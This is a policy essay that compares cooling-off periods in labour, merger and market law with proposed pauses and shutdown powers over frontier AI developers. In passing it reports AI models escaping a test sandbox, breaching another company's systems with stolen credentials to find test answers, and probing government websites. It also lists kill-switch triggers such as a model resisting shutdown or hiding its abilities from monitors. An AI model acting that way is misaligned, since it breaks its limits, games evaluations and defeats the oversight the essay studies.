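# Statutory cooling-off periods as a template for mandated pauses in frontier AI development

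## What a cooling-off period is and what an AI pause would stop

A cooling-off period is a limited time, set by law, during which an otherwise lawful activity may not start or continue. United States law contains several. A federal court can order strikers back to work for up to 80 days when their strike threatens the nation's health or safety. Large companies that want to merge must wait, usually for 30 days, while antitrust officials examine the deal. Stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall by a set percentage within a day. Legislatures sometimes impose a moratorium, which halts a whole class of activity, often until someone has written rules for it.

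Since 2023 various people, including many who build the technology, have discussed halting the development of frontier AI models, meaning models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. They have mostly cited precedents other than cooling-off periods. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) cited human cloning and gain-of-function research, which gives organisms such as viruses new abilities, as work that society had already "hit pause" on. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cited a Cold War missile treaty as evidence that rivals can check on each other. The comparison with strikes, mergers and stock markets therefore comes from outside the debate, but it is useful because legislators and regulators had to settle in binding text several questions that pause proposals tend to leave open.

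Unlike a ban, a cooling-off period ends. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that a bill Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled in September 2026 would permanently outlaw artificial superintelligence, roughly AI that far exceeds people at nearly everything. The distinction is less clear when a halt ends only on a condition that may never be met. A 2025 statement from the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, along with strong public support. That prohibition could formally end, but a company might find it hard to tell from a ban.

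Someone who needs a licence may not act until an official approves. Under a merger waiting period, by contrast, the companies may close their deal when the time runs out unless the government has asked for more information or gone to court. Cooling-off periods also differ from penalties, which follow a breach. They apply to unions, companies and traders who have broken no law, which is part of why legislators keep them short.

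### Five questions to ask of any halt

Any law of this type has to answer five questions.

1. What triggers the halt? The trigger may be an event, a measurement or somebody's finding.
2. Who decides that the trigger has occurred?
3. What exactly stops?
4. How long does the halt last?
5. What ends it? This is the release condition, and it can be the passing of time, a finding, a settlement or a new rule.

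The last two questions can have different answers. A strike injunction expires after 80 days even if the dispute hasn't eased, while a moratorium that lasts until new rules are adopted may have no end date.

| | Strike injunction | Merger waiting period | Circuit breaker | Moratorium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A strike or lockout, actual or threatened, that would imperil national health or safety | A planned merger above a set size | A fall of 7, 13 or 20 percent in the S&P 500 share index from the previous day's close | A judgment that existing rules do not fit the activity |
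| Who decides | The President starts the process and a federal court issues the order | Nobody: the wait applies to every such deal, and an agency can extend it | Nobody: the halt is automatic | Usually a legislature, sometimes an agency |
| What stops | The strike or lockout | Completion of the merger | Trading in shares across US exchanges | A whole class of activity |
| How long | Up to 80 days | Usually 30 days, longer if the agency demands more information | 15 minutes, or the rest of the day after a 20 percent fall | Months or years, sometimes with no date |
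| What ends it | A settlement or the end of the period | The end of the period, or early clearance | The end of the period | New rules, a set date or repeal |

In the strike, merger and market cases, the law stops one narrow act and lets everything around it continue. Strikers return to work while their union keeps bargaining. Merging companies keep running their separate businesses. Investors who can't trade can still read the news and reconsider, which is the purpose of the halt. An AI pause is harder to confine to one act, because the work that continues may itself be what worries people.

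### The stages a law could stop

An AI model goes through several stages, and a law could stop any of them. In research, staff look for better methods and test them in small experiments. Training is the computation that produces or improves a model. One such computation is called a training run, and its size is often measured in total operations. Internal use begins when the developer's staff and systems start using the model, including to build the next one. Release gives outsiders access to it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, groups the company's safeguards in nearly the same way, under research, internal deployment and external deployment.

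Release is the easiest stage to see from outside, and the US government has already interfered with it. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that Anthropic took its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models offline for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to postpone the general launch of GPT-5.6 and divide access to it into restricted tiers. Nolan does not suggest that either company had to stop training.

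A halt on releases can miss models used only inside a company, as an event that same summer showed. During an internal test in July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of their sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and got onto the open internet. They then used stolen credentials to breach the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, to look for the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. One model was newly released, but the more capable one was a research prototype that OpenAI said it had never intended to release. A law that only held back releases would not have applied to the prototype. If internal work continued, such a law would presumably also widen the gap between the models a company uses in-house and those the public can get. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has warned that this gap is growing and is a source of power for the company.

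Stopping training above some level comes closer to stopping development itself, but existing models stay in service and research continues, so a developer might come out of the halt with better methods than it had going in. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes a stricter version, a temporary pause on all improvement of frontier capabilities, including those of internal models. One way to enforce it would be to make companies use all their computing power for inference for outside customers, which means running finished models to answer requests. This would make frontier training impossible while revenue kept coming in. The group noted that companies could still build up generated data for later training, and human engineers could go on making models cheaper to run. Under a milder scheme, in which perhaps 70 percent of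 computing power must serve customers, the group would also want companies to agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data. Otherwise an outside firm could do some of the work and pass back the results.

A law could instead restrict how companies use models internally, without limiting training or release. The concern is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems would design and train their own successors. Anthropic reports that its Claude models already write more than 80 percent of the lines of code it merges into production. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies might be allowed to use a model for AI research only after about nine months have passed since its training finished. The public would then probably get each model before the developer could use it for AI research, which reverses the usual order. However, an auditor would have to decide what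 counts as helping with AI research, which sounds harder than checking whether a product has gone on sale.

Companies that have paused voluntarily have stopped some stages of development and not others. In August 2026 OpenAI announced a two-week halt to reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for deployment. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026), its largest planned reinforcement learning run also stayed on hold, while smaller training runs and evaluations went ahead. OpenAI paused training of its latest models again in September, after its agents behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* quotes the company as saying it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".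 OpenAI itself decided what would trigger a pause, whether to pause and on what condition to resume.

### How the debate reached lawmakers

The demand for a pause became widely known on March 22, 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a group that works on large-scale risks from technology, published its open letter. The signatories, eventually more than 31,000, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, for at least six months. They said they were not calling for a pause on AI development in general. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to cover all the key actors, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly.

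The letter gave clear answers to only two of the five questions: what should stop, and for how long at a minimum. It did not explain how to measure "more powerful than GPT-4" or name anyone to judge whether a training run counted. The signatories wanted laboratories and independent experts to spend the pause writing shared safety protocols, but did not require the protocols to be ready before the pause ended.

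No laboratory paused, and the Future of Life Institute wrote in its *Statement* (2026) that the letter "was not heeded". Felstead (2026), a lawyer who studies competition and AI, argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that this was because no company could be confident that the others would follow.

Anthropic addressed the same difficulty in June 2026, arguing that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. It wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. This is an expectation, not a promise, and it depends on verification systems that did not yet exist. Anthropic acknowledged that these would be hard to build, since several well-funded laboratories in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions, and training runs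 are much easier to hide than missile silos. It thought that stopping alone would mostly change who was in the lead. It added that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates", which covers three of the five questions, but it did not propose answers.

A pause agreed among companies could conflict with US antitrust law, which forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts ordinarily condemn a deal between competitors to limit output without hearing any justification, and a coordinated pause is, in form, a deal between competitors to stop developing and selling products. Felstead points out that the features that would make such a pause credible, such as firm commitments, inspection and consequences for cheating, are also what a plaintiff would use to prove that the agreement exists. A statute requiring developers to stop at a stated level of capability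 would largely remove the problem, since obeying a binding law is not a conspiracy. This is a strong reason to want a pause in law even if every leading company were willing to pause voluntarily. In June, Felstead saw no sign that such a statute was coming.

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,224 signatures the next day, when the blogger thezvi reproduced it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and later passed 1,300. Many senior people signed, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the text. By one estimate based on LinkedIn headcounts, the signatories made up nearly 10 percent of Anthropic's staff, about 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's.

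The signatories asked the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools" that the world would need if it ever wanted "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask any company to slow down at that point, and they named no trigger or length for a future slowdown. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities without necessarily stopping it. The Institute for Progress calls the term vague and offers its own reading, in which crossing a risk threshold would shift computing power and talent away from the most dangerous automated research and towards safety work or wider use of existing models. Under that reading, AI could still improve much faster than it does today. The statement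 is good evidence that people inside the laboratories want the means to slow down, but not that they want a mandatory halt.

On September 3, five state legislators who had led the way on their states' frontier AI safety laws went a step further. Andrew Gounardes and Alex Bores of New York, Daniel Didech and Mary Edly-Allen of Illinois, and Scott Wiener of California called on all frontier laboratories to immediately set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework", which the laboratories would negotiate jointly and third parties could verify (Gounardes, Bores and colleagues, 2026, *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down*). They wanted the cooperation to last until progress on safety had demonstrably overtaken the race for capability. This is a release condition of sorts, but it does not specify how to measure that progress or who would judge it.

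It is a little odd for legislators to ask companies for an agreement when they could propose a law. The legislators explained that they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act, and that they did not regard the framework as a replacement for legislation. But Felstead had warned in June about just this sort of jointly negotiated agreement to slow down, and the appeal does not address the antitrust problem.

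No jurisdiction appears to have enacted a pause on frontier AI development as of early December 2026. The nearest candidates would be the laws that these five legislators sponsored, but AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the California, New York and Illinois statutes, describes them as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Congress has not passed the bills that would let federal officials order a developer to stop, and the administration has opposed the idea. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

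## Court-ordered strike delays and what they achieved

The 80-day strike injunction comes from the Taft-Hartley Act, which Congress passed over President Truman's veto in 1947, after the largest wave of strikes the country had yet seen. In the winter of 1945–46, workers had shut down steel mills, docks, refineries, car plants and some utilities, and Republicans won Congress after making the unrest a major theme of their campaign. The law professor Dennis Nolan calls the act's emergency provisions a "half-hearted compromise" in *We Didn’t Have Time to Train the Monkeys!*. Outlawing the biggest strikes would have left the underlying disputes unresolved, and unions and employers both opposed compulsory arbitration, in which an outsider settles a dispute by dictating the terms. Congress therefore settled on delay, combined with mediation and public pressure.

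Rehmus, a federal mediator who had worked on one of the act's first ten uses, reviewed all ten in 1953 in *The Operation of the National Emergency Provisions of the Labor Management Relations*. On Rehmus's reading, the act's two sponsors wanted different things from the delay. Representative Hartley wanted a way to stop John L. Lewis, the head of the mineworkers' union, while Senator Taft wanted to enforce a delay and encourage the parties to settle. How successful the act looks depends on which aim it is judged by, because it did fairly well at stopping strikes for a while and much less well at settling them.

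### From the President's finding to day 80

Under the U.S. Code, the procedure starts when the President believes that an actual or threatened strike or lockout (when the employer shuts the workers out) affects all or a substantial part of an industry and would "imperil the national health or safety". The President may then appoint a board of inquiry, which can summon witnesses and documents. The board reports the facts and each side's position to the President, who must publish the report. The board may not recommend terms.

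After receiving the report, the President may direct the Attorney General to ask a federal district court for an injunction, an order to stop the strike or lockout. The court must find for itself that the stoppage affects an entire industry or a substantial part of one, and that it will imperil the national health or safety if it continues. The President has already formed an opinion on both points. If the court finds both, it may issue the order, and either side can appeal.

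The figure of 80 days is a sum of three shorter periods.

- For the first 60 days the two sides must make every effort to settle, with help from the Federal Mediation and Conciliation Service, the government's mediators. Neither has to accept anything the mediators suggest. If the dispute is still open on day 60, the board reports again, this time with the employer's last offer.
- Within the next 15 days the National Labor Relations Board, the agency that runs union elections, holds a secret ballot of the workers on that offer.
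- Within 5 more days the agency certifies the result to the Attorney General.

The Attorney General must then ask the court to lift the injunction, and the court must agree. The U.S. Code requires this whatever the result of the vote, even if a strike would still be dangerous. The workers may strike again immediately. The President sends Congress a report with any recommendations, and Congress can pass a law or do nothing.

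The ballot rests on the theory that militant leaders were dragging unwilling workers into strikes, and that the workers would accept a reasonable offer if asked in private. Nolan calls this a myth. In the first dispute to go through the procedure, at the Oak Ridge atomic laboratory in 1948, workers rejected the offer by 771 votes to 26. The vote takes up a quarter of the 80 days, yet by Nolan's count the government had held 17 ballots by 2002 without a single acceptance. The 80 days came from adding up administrative steps, and nobody seems to have based the total on how long a hard negotiation takes.

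### How often Presidents used it, and what followed

Sources give the number of uses as 32, 35 or 37. These figures mostly count disputes for which a President appointed a board, not all of which led to an injunction. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *National Emergency Disputes* (1969), the official record of the first two decades, lists 29 boards up to the end of 1968. The government sought injunctions in 25 of those disputes, and the courts granted them all. In *Death by Lethal Injunction* (2001), a critical history, LeRoy and Johnson count 32 disputes by 1978, with court-issued injunctions in 27. They write that Presidents sought an injunction in every dispute, but their own table includes several without one.

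Nolan counts 35 uses before 2002. The Congressional Research Service's *The UPS-Teamsters Labor Dispute and Taft-Hartley's National Emergency Provisions* (2023) lists 37 uses of the section that creates a board, including the one in 2002. After 1968, presidents appointed boards only for dock disputes in 1971, coal in 1978 and the West Coast ports in 2002. The 1971 disputes involved more than one union and coast, so the higher totals probably come from dividing them into more separate disputes.

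For outcomes, the 1969 record has the clearest breakdown.

| Outcome of the 29 disputes, 1947–68 | Disputes |
|---|---|
| No injunction and no strike | 3 |
| A strike, but no injunction | 1 |
| An injunction and no strike at any stage | 2 |
| A strike, then settlement within the 80 days | 13 |
| A strike, then settlement after the 80 days without a further stoppage | 3 |
| Settlement only after the 80 days and a strike that followed them | 7 |

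Five of the seven strikes in the last row resumed after an injunction had interrupted them, and the other two began after an injunction had postponed them. Six of the seven disputes involved dockworkers on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts, whose industry went through the procedure seven times in two decades. Wiseman (2024), in *Here’s how Biden could use a 1947 law to suspend the dockworkers’*, summarises a later tally by the Congressional Research Service, in which the parties settled in about half of all 37 uses and workers went ahead with a strike in nine.

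Some of the 13 settlements under the 25 injunctions owed little to the injunction. LeRoy and Johnson's table lists the 1951 copper and metals dispute as settled during the injunction period, but according to Rehmus, the most important parties had reached agreement the day before the board first met. The table lists the 1949–50 coal strike the same way, though the miners ignored the order. Among the first ten uses, Rehmus found only one settlement that came during the cooling-off period as Congress intended, at a locomotive company's plant in Dunkirk, New York, and credited the mediators for it.

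A plausible explanation for the failures is that injunctions delay the pressure to settle. In many industries, negotiators traditionally settle at the last minute, when a strike is about to cost both sides money. An injunction postpones that deadline to day 80. The Labor Department concluded, in a passage that LeRoy and Johnson quote, that most bargaining sessions during an injunction just repeat the disagreement until a stoppage is close again. Acting early makes this worse. In one maritime dispute, the President appointed a board twelve days before the contract ran out, when a deal would normally be expected. But if the President waits until the strike has begun, the country loses production while the board sits and the lawyers prepare their case, as it did for two weeks in the metals dispute.

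Negotiators also learned to plan for the procedure. An employer that expected an injunction could count on continued production, so it had less reason to compromise beforehand. Rehmus thought that some union leaders also welcomed an injunction when their members had little desire to strike or when the public might accuse the union of harming national defence.

### Steel, 1959

The 1959 steel strike was the biggest test of the act, and accounted for almost half of the 85 million working days lost to strikes in the 29 disputes. Talks broke down in July, largely over the companies' demand for more control of local working practices, and the United Steelworkers walked out on July 15. President Eisenhower said that day that conditions did not yet justify an injunction. Customers had been stockpiling steel since the winter, so he had time to wait. But the strike stopped about 85 percent of national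 production, and stocks fell from 24.8 million tons to 10 million.

Eisenhower appointed a board on October 9, and it reported on October 19, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit's *United States of America v. United Steelworkers of America* (1959). A district court in Pittsburgh issued the injunction two days later. The union appealed, and Time's *Aspirin for Steel* reported that the appeal had delayed the return to work by more than two weeks by the time the Supreme Court ruled on November 7, the 116th day of the strike. About 500,000 workers then had to go back. It took 29 days to get from the President's first formal step to an order that could not be appealed.

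The union argued that the act was unconstitutional because whether a strike endangers the country is a question of policy, and courts may decide only legal disputes. In *United Steelworkers of America v. United States* (1959), eight of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices disagreed. They held that Congress had given the public a right to uninterrupted production, for a time, in industries vital to national health or safety, and that a court could protect this right like any other. In 1952 the same court had struck down President Truman's attempt to keep the steel mills open by seizing them without statutory authority.

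The government and the union also disagreed about the meaning of "national health". The government said it included the health of the economy, while the union said it meant people's physical health. The majority did not settle the question, because it found that the strike threatened national safety by holding up missile programmes, nuclear submarines and steel for military bases overseas.

Justice William O. Douglas, the lone dissenter, agreed that a court could act to protect defence production but objected to the size of the order. Only a fraction of the industry's steel went to defence, and the district court had not asked what fraction of the mills could make it. Douglas wrote that perhaps 5,000 or 10,000 workers would have been enough, and that a court that sent back 500,000 was acting as "a rubber stamp for the President". The majority replied that Congress had not meant injunctions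 to depend on such inquiries. A study for the Labor Department, published in 1961, later supported Douglas on the facts, citing a Commerce Department conclusion that partial operation could have met defence needs, technically and economically. The majority may still have read the act correctly, since its text refers to stopping the strike and provides no method for stopping only part of it.

LeRoy and Johnson list the steel strike as settled during the injunction period, but the Congressional Research Service leaves it out of its chart of outcomes because the several unions involved settled at different stages.

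### The docks in 1971 and coal in 1978

West Coast dockworkers had been on strike since the start of July 1971 when President Nixon created a board of inquiry on October 4. A court then ordered them back to work, which reopened the ports for the autumn but did not lead to a settlement. In January 1972, after the injunction ended, they struck again and stayed out for about another month.

Also in 1971, Judge Marovitz in Chicago refused the government's request to stop a strike by a single dockworkers' local that was holding up 35 million bushels of corn and soybeans. The judge found that this was ordinary economic harm, with no threat to national defence, and that calling it a danger to "national health or safety" would stretch the words too far. Strikes work by causing economic harm, the judge pointed out, so every strike hurts somebody. This was one of very few times when the requirement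 that a court make its own finding stopped a President.

In March 1978, with coal miners on strike since the previous year, President Carter appointed a board and obtained a temporary restraining order, a short-term version of the injunction. The miners ignored it. In Nolan's account, the court declined to issue anything longer once it became clear that Carter could not or would not enforce the order, though LeRoy and Johnson treat 1978 as the last injunction of the period. Miners had also defied an injunction in 1950, after Lewis formally told them to obey it, and a court then acquitted the union of contempt because the government could not prove that the union was behind the refusal. An order against strikers depends on many thousands of miners being willing to turn up, whereas an order against a company has an obvious target if the company disobeys.

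After 1978 no President used the provisions for 24 years.

### The ports in 2002, and a refusal in 2024

President George W. Bush revived the procedure in October 2002 to stop a lockout by employers rather than a strike. West Coast dockworkers, who were bargaining over new technology, had begun what their union called a safety campaign. The shipping companies called it a slowdown and said it cut productivity by 60 percent. On September 27 they locked the workers out of 29 ports, which handled about half of the country's container traffic, just as shops were stocking up for Christmas. The two sides disagreed mainly over who would get the clerk jobs that computers and bar codes would create. Nolan estimated that this affected between 50 and 100 positions.

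Nolan sat on the three-member board of inquiry and has described its work. Bush created the board on the morning of October 7 and wanted its report the next day. The board heard each side for about an hour in a closed session and learned little new. Government lawyers typed up the draft while the members had dinner. Another member remarked that trained monkeys could have done the job. A court issued a temporary order on October 8, the day the report arrived, and a full injunction on October 16.

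This time the parties settled, signing a six-year contract on November 23 after three weeks of intense mediation resolved the technology dispute. The union won the new clerical jobs and job security for existing clerks. The employers won the freedom to use the new equipment and to cut 400 other jobs through retirements and transfers. Nolan thinks the mediators were the only part of the procedure that contributed anything. That seems to slightly understate the role of the injunction, which reopened the ports and gave the mediators seven weeks to work with, but nobody can tell from one case whether the parties would have taken as long without it.

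Presidents have also declined to act. President Clinton let a strike at the delivery company UPS run for 15 days in 1997, explaining that the law required "severe damage to the country". In October 2024, when 45,000 dockworkers closed 36 ports from Maine to Texas, manufacturers and retailers pressed President Biden for an injunction. Biden instead told the port companies to resume negotiations. Wiseman noted that an election was weeks away and that Vice President Harris was relying on support from organised labour. The two sides reached a tentative wage deal and suspended the strike on October 3, its third day. A trigger that depends on a President's opinion can therefore go unused for reasons unrelated to the danger. Biden's refusal may have helped the two sides settle, because both knew that no order was coming to relieve the pressure on them.

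### Railways: what happens when someone decides at the end

Railways and airlines come under an older law, the Railway Labor Act of 1926, which delays a strike in stages. Federal mediators can first keep the two sides talking for as long as they think it useful. If the mediators give up and either side refuses arbitration, a 30-day wait begins. The President may then appoint an emergency board, which has 30 days to report, and neither side may act until 30 days after that. The emergency board recommends terms, which a Taft-Hartley board may not do.

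When the stages end without a settlement, Congress often steps in. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2022), a business lobby, lists 18 laws passed between 1963 and 1994 to intervene in rail disputes. Congress imposed another rail contract in December 2022. By the chamber's descriptions, seven of the 18 laws only extended the waiting time, at least at first. Others imposed the emergency board's recommendations, sent the dispute to binding arbitration or fixed pay directly.

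Congress repeatedly extended the wait, found that the delay had not been enough, and settled the dispute itself. In March 1970 it extended the wait, and in April it imposed the terms of an agreement that one union had failed to ratify. In August 1988 it extended the wait at the Chicago and Northwestern railway, and in September it imposed the board's recommendations. In 1967 it passed three laws in four months to deal with one dispute. The first extended the wait and set up a panel, the second extended the wait again, and the third made the panel's proposal binding once another board had reviewed it. More delay did sometimes work without an imposed result, as in 1994, when a single railway and its union reached agreement within a four-month extension.

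However, the Labor Department's steel study warned that when the government offers negotiators another way to a settlement, they almost always take it rather than settle themselves. A railway union or company that expects Congress to adopt the board's report may hold out for a favorable one. The Taft-Hartley procedure partly avoids this problem because its board cannot make recommendations, but that restriction is also why the board achieves so little.

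### Whom the delay helped

Unions regarded the injunctions as a weapon for employers, and LeRoy and Johnson make this case most fully. A strike puts pressure on an employer only while it lasts. An injunction removes that pressure because the factory runs again, while the workers return on the old terms or on whatever terms the company is offering. The President has also told the public that the union is endangering the country. LeRoy and Johnson argue that this damaged support for unions generally and made them more reluctant to strike. They add that injunctions prolong disputes, and that longer strikes tend to end in the employer's favour.

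LeRoy and Johnson also fault the evidence on which courts acted. In a 1968 dock case, cabinet members and other officials submitted short written statements that the union could not cross-examine, and the court projected the losses over a full year without explaining why the strike would last that long. In 1967, at a company that made helicopter engines for the war in Vietnam, the board had a single day for its inquiry. LeRoy and Johnson compare such findings with two later studies for the Labor Department, of steel strikes in 1961 and of dock strikes in 1970, which found that people had seriously exaggerated the economic damage. Companies build up stocks before a strike and catch up afterwards, so a strike only delays much of their output. Nolan likewise calls the widely quoted estimates for 2002, of one or two billion dollars a day, "wildly inflated".

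LeRoy and Johnson make a stronger case that judges deferred to the President on the evidence than that injunctions had a long-term effect on strikes. They report that courts granted 80 percent of petitions, but that seems to be a share of all the disputes. Courts granted close to 100 percent of actual petitions, which supports the claim of deference. Steel strikes averaged about 100 a year in the 1950s and roughly half that in most years after the 1959 injunction. But they had already dropped to 75 in 1957 and 58 in 1958, and steelmakers faced growing foreign competition. LeRoy and Johnson call this long-term evidence only suggestive.

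Defenders of the injunctions can point out that the Bureau of Labor Statistics judged them effective in halting or preventing strikes in 24 of 25 disputes, with coal in 1949–50 the exception. Jones (1965) concedes in *The National Emergency Disputes Provisions of the Taft-Hartley Act* that the provisions had generally stopped strikes for a time. After the first 15 disputes, Time's *Taft-Hartley* called the record "better than fair".

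The defence of the procedure is most convincing where one plant made something that nobody else could supply soon. The helicopter engine company was one example. Another, in 1966, was the only maker of a heat-resistant lining for fighter jet engines, and stocks had nearly run out during a long strike. The argument that a strike only delays output is weak when so little is left. The procedure did not always favour the employer, either. In 2002 it ended a lockout, and the union then won the point it cared about most.

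### A halt with nobody to bargain with

The bills in Congress that would let officials order an AI developer to stop would create a power of the same general type as a strike injunction, although an injunction restarts an activity and a halt would suspend one. The larger difference is in how the emergency can end. A union and an employer can sign a contract, and a strike costs both of them money until they do. A developer under a halt order has no such counterpart, because its dispute is with the government over whether its model or methods are dangerous. If the order lapses on day 80 even if the dispute is unresolved, the developer's best course may be to wait.

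In an AI pause, the nearest equivalent to a strike settlement might be for the developer to fix a fault, such as one that let a model escape its test environment, or to produce evidence of safety that satisfies a named official. A law would have to specify which is required and who judges whether the developer has done it. Otherwise the pause could end with the problem unresolved, as happened when the early strike injunctions expired and, in the words of Cyrus Ching, the first head of the federal mediation service, "we still had the same problems".

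A delay can be useful even without a settlement if people use it to prepare. Eighty days of steelmaking refilled warehouses, so a second strike would have taken longer to cause shortages. Banks, hospitals and software companies might similarly use an AI pause to fix security holes before a model that can find them goes into wider use. Somebody would have to tell them what to look for, and the pause would have to last long enough for them to make the fixes.

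Taft-Hartley's ban on recommendations would also make little sense for AI. In 1947 Congress wanted outsiders to leave wages to the people bargaining over them, but in an AI emergency the government would need advice on which tests to require and which safeguards would be enough. A railway emergency board is a better model, though a board for AI would need more than the day that Nolan's board had in 2002, because an AI developer might be the only one who knows what its model did, while both sides in 2002 already knew the facts of their dispute.

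An AI halt could also favour one side, and the winners might be companies outside the dispute. If officials stop one developer, its competitors gain time and have no reason to want the matter resolved. Anthropic worries that stopping alone would mostly change who is in the lead, and this applies just as much when the stop is compulsory. Halting the whole industry removes that advantage but invites Douglas's objection about the 500,000 steelworkers, because it stops a great deal of work that poses no danger. It would also favour the company with the best model already on sale, which could go on selling it while a rival about to overtake it had to wait.

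## Bills that would let officials order an AI developer to stop

In 2026 members of Congress proposed several bills that would let a federal official order an AI company to stop running, releasing or developing a model. The sponsors do not appear to have based the bills on strike law. In most of the bills, the order would apply to one company's model rather than the whole industry. The emergency orders would also take effect only after someone finds a danger, which makes them less demanding than a waiting period or a moratorium.

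### Why the sponsors want the power

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Lieu said that AI was shifting from answering questions to taking actions, according to his office's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). A system that takes actions can do damage before anyone looks at its output, and Lieu warned that it might also resist attempts to stop it. He therefore wants the federal government to have "the clear authority and process" to shut such a system down.

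Officials already have some power over models, but they have had to improvise. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get government approval before foreign nationals could use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this an unprecedented use of export control laws. Those laws govern transfers of sensitive technology, so they are poorly suited to a model that is dangerous wherever it runs.

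The alternative is to rely on the companies. "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception," said Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). She complained that companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments and hack other firms. OpenAI paused some of its training in August and September, but it chose the timing and conditions itself, and a company with a rival close behind might choose differently.

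Supporters also say the industry would benefit. Mark Beall, who leads the AI Policy Network, which backs the Kill Switch Act, compared such controls to the brakes that let drivers go fast. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, said a different bill, the FRONTIER Act, would give developers "clear rules of the road" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

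This case is appealing largely because people can accept it without thinking that AI is advancing too fast. They need only believe that a model might one day be dangerous enough to turn off, and that Congress should decide beforehand who may give the order. That seems a convincing reason to have some emergency power, but it doesn't settle how the power should work, and the bills differ a good deal on that.

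### What each text provides

In the table below, "silent" means the bill's text has no provision on the point. "Not reported" means the news reports and sponsors' statements discussed here don't mention one, though the bill's text may include one.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | Kennedy's bill | FRONTIER Act, July version | SAFE AI Act draft | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An incident has occurred, such as a model resisting shutdown, or unintended conduct that causes 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | Not reported | An imminent risk of 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | "Serious and immediate danger" | A foreseeable, imminent risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage |
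| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence | Not reported | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Commerce | A federal court, when Commerce petitions it |
| Role of a court | Review afterwards | Not reported | Review afterwards | Not reported | Must approve the order first |
| What must stop | Whatever is proportionate, from one user's access to the whole system | Not reported | Development, deployment or internal use of the model | Not reported in detail | Release or use of the model |
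| Maximum length | Silent | Not reported | 45 days for a provisional order, 90 for a final one | Not reported | Not reported |
| Renewal | Silent | Not reported | Only on a fresh finding | Not reported | Not reported |
| Penalties | Up to $20 million a day | Not reported | Up to $10 million per violation per day, and criminal liability for willful violations | Civil penalties, amounts not reported | Not reported |

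Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to introduce a bill that would require developers to build a shutdown mechanism into their AI systems (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). That requirement would not by itself let an official order a developer to use the mechanism. Stanciuc also cites an Associated Press survey of Congress from that week in September, in which senators of both parties expected no AI bill to advance.

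The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would apply to companies that offer outsiders an AI system built with more than $100 million worth of computing power and that earned at least $500 million from such technology in the previous year. These companies would have to maintain the ability to cut off users, stop the model from answering requests and shut it down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do any of these things after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Covered incidents include deaths and large losses. They also include a model interfering with a shutdown instruction, hiding its abilities from a monitoring system or pursuing a goal that its developer did not intend, even if it does no damage.

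The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026) presents this power as covering any system that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text is narrower, because the Secretary can act only after an incident. A test that revealed a dangerous ability would not be enough, since the definition of an incident excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", meaning deliberate attempts to find a model's flaws.

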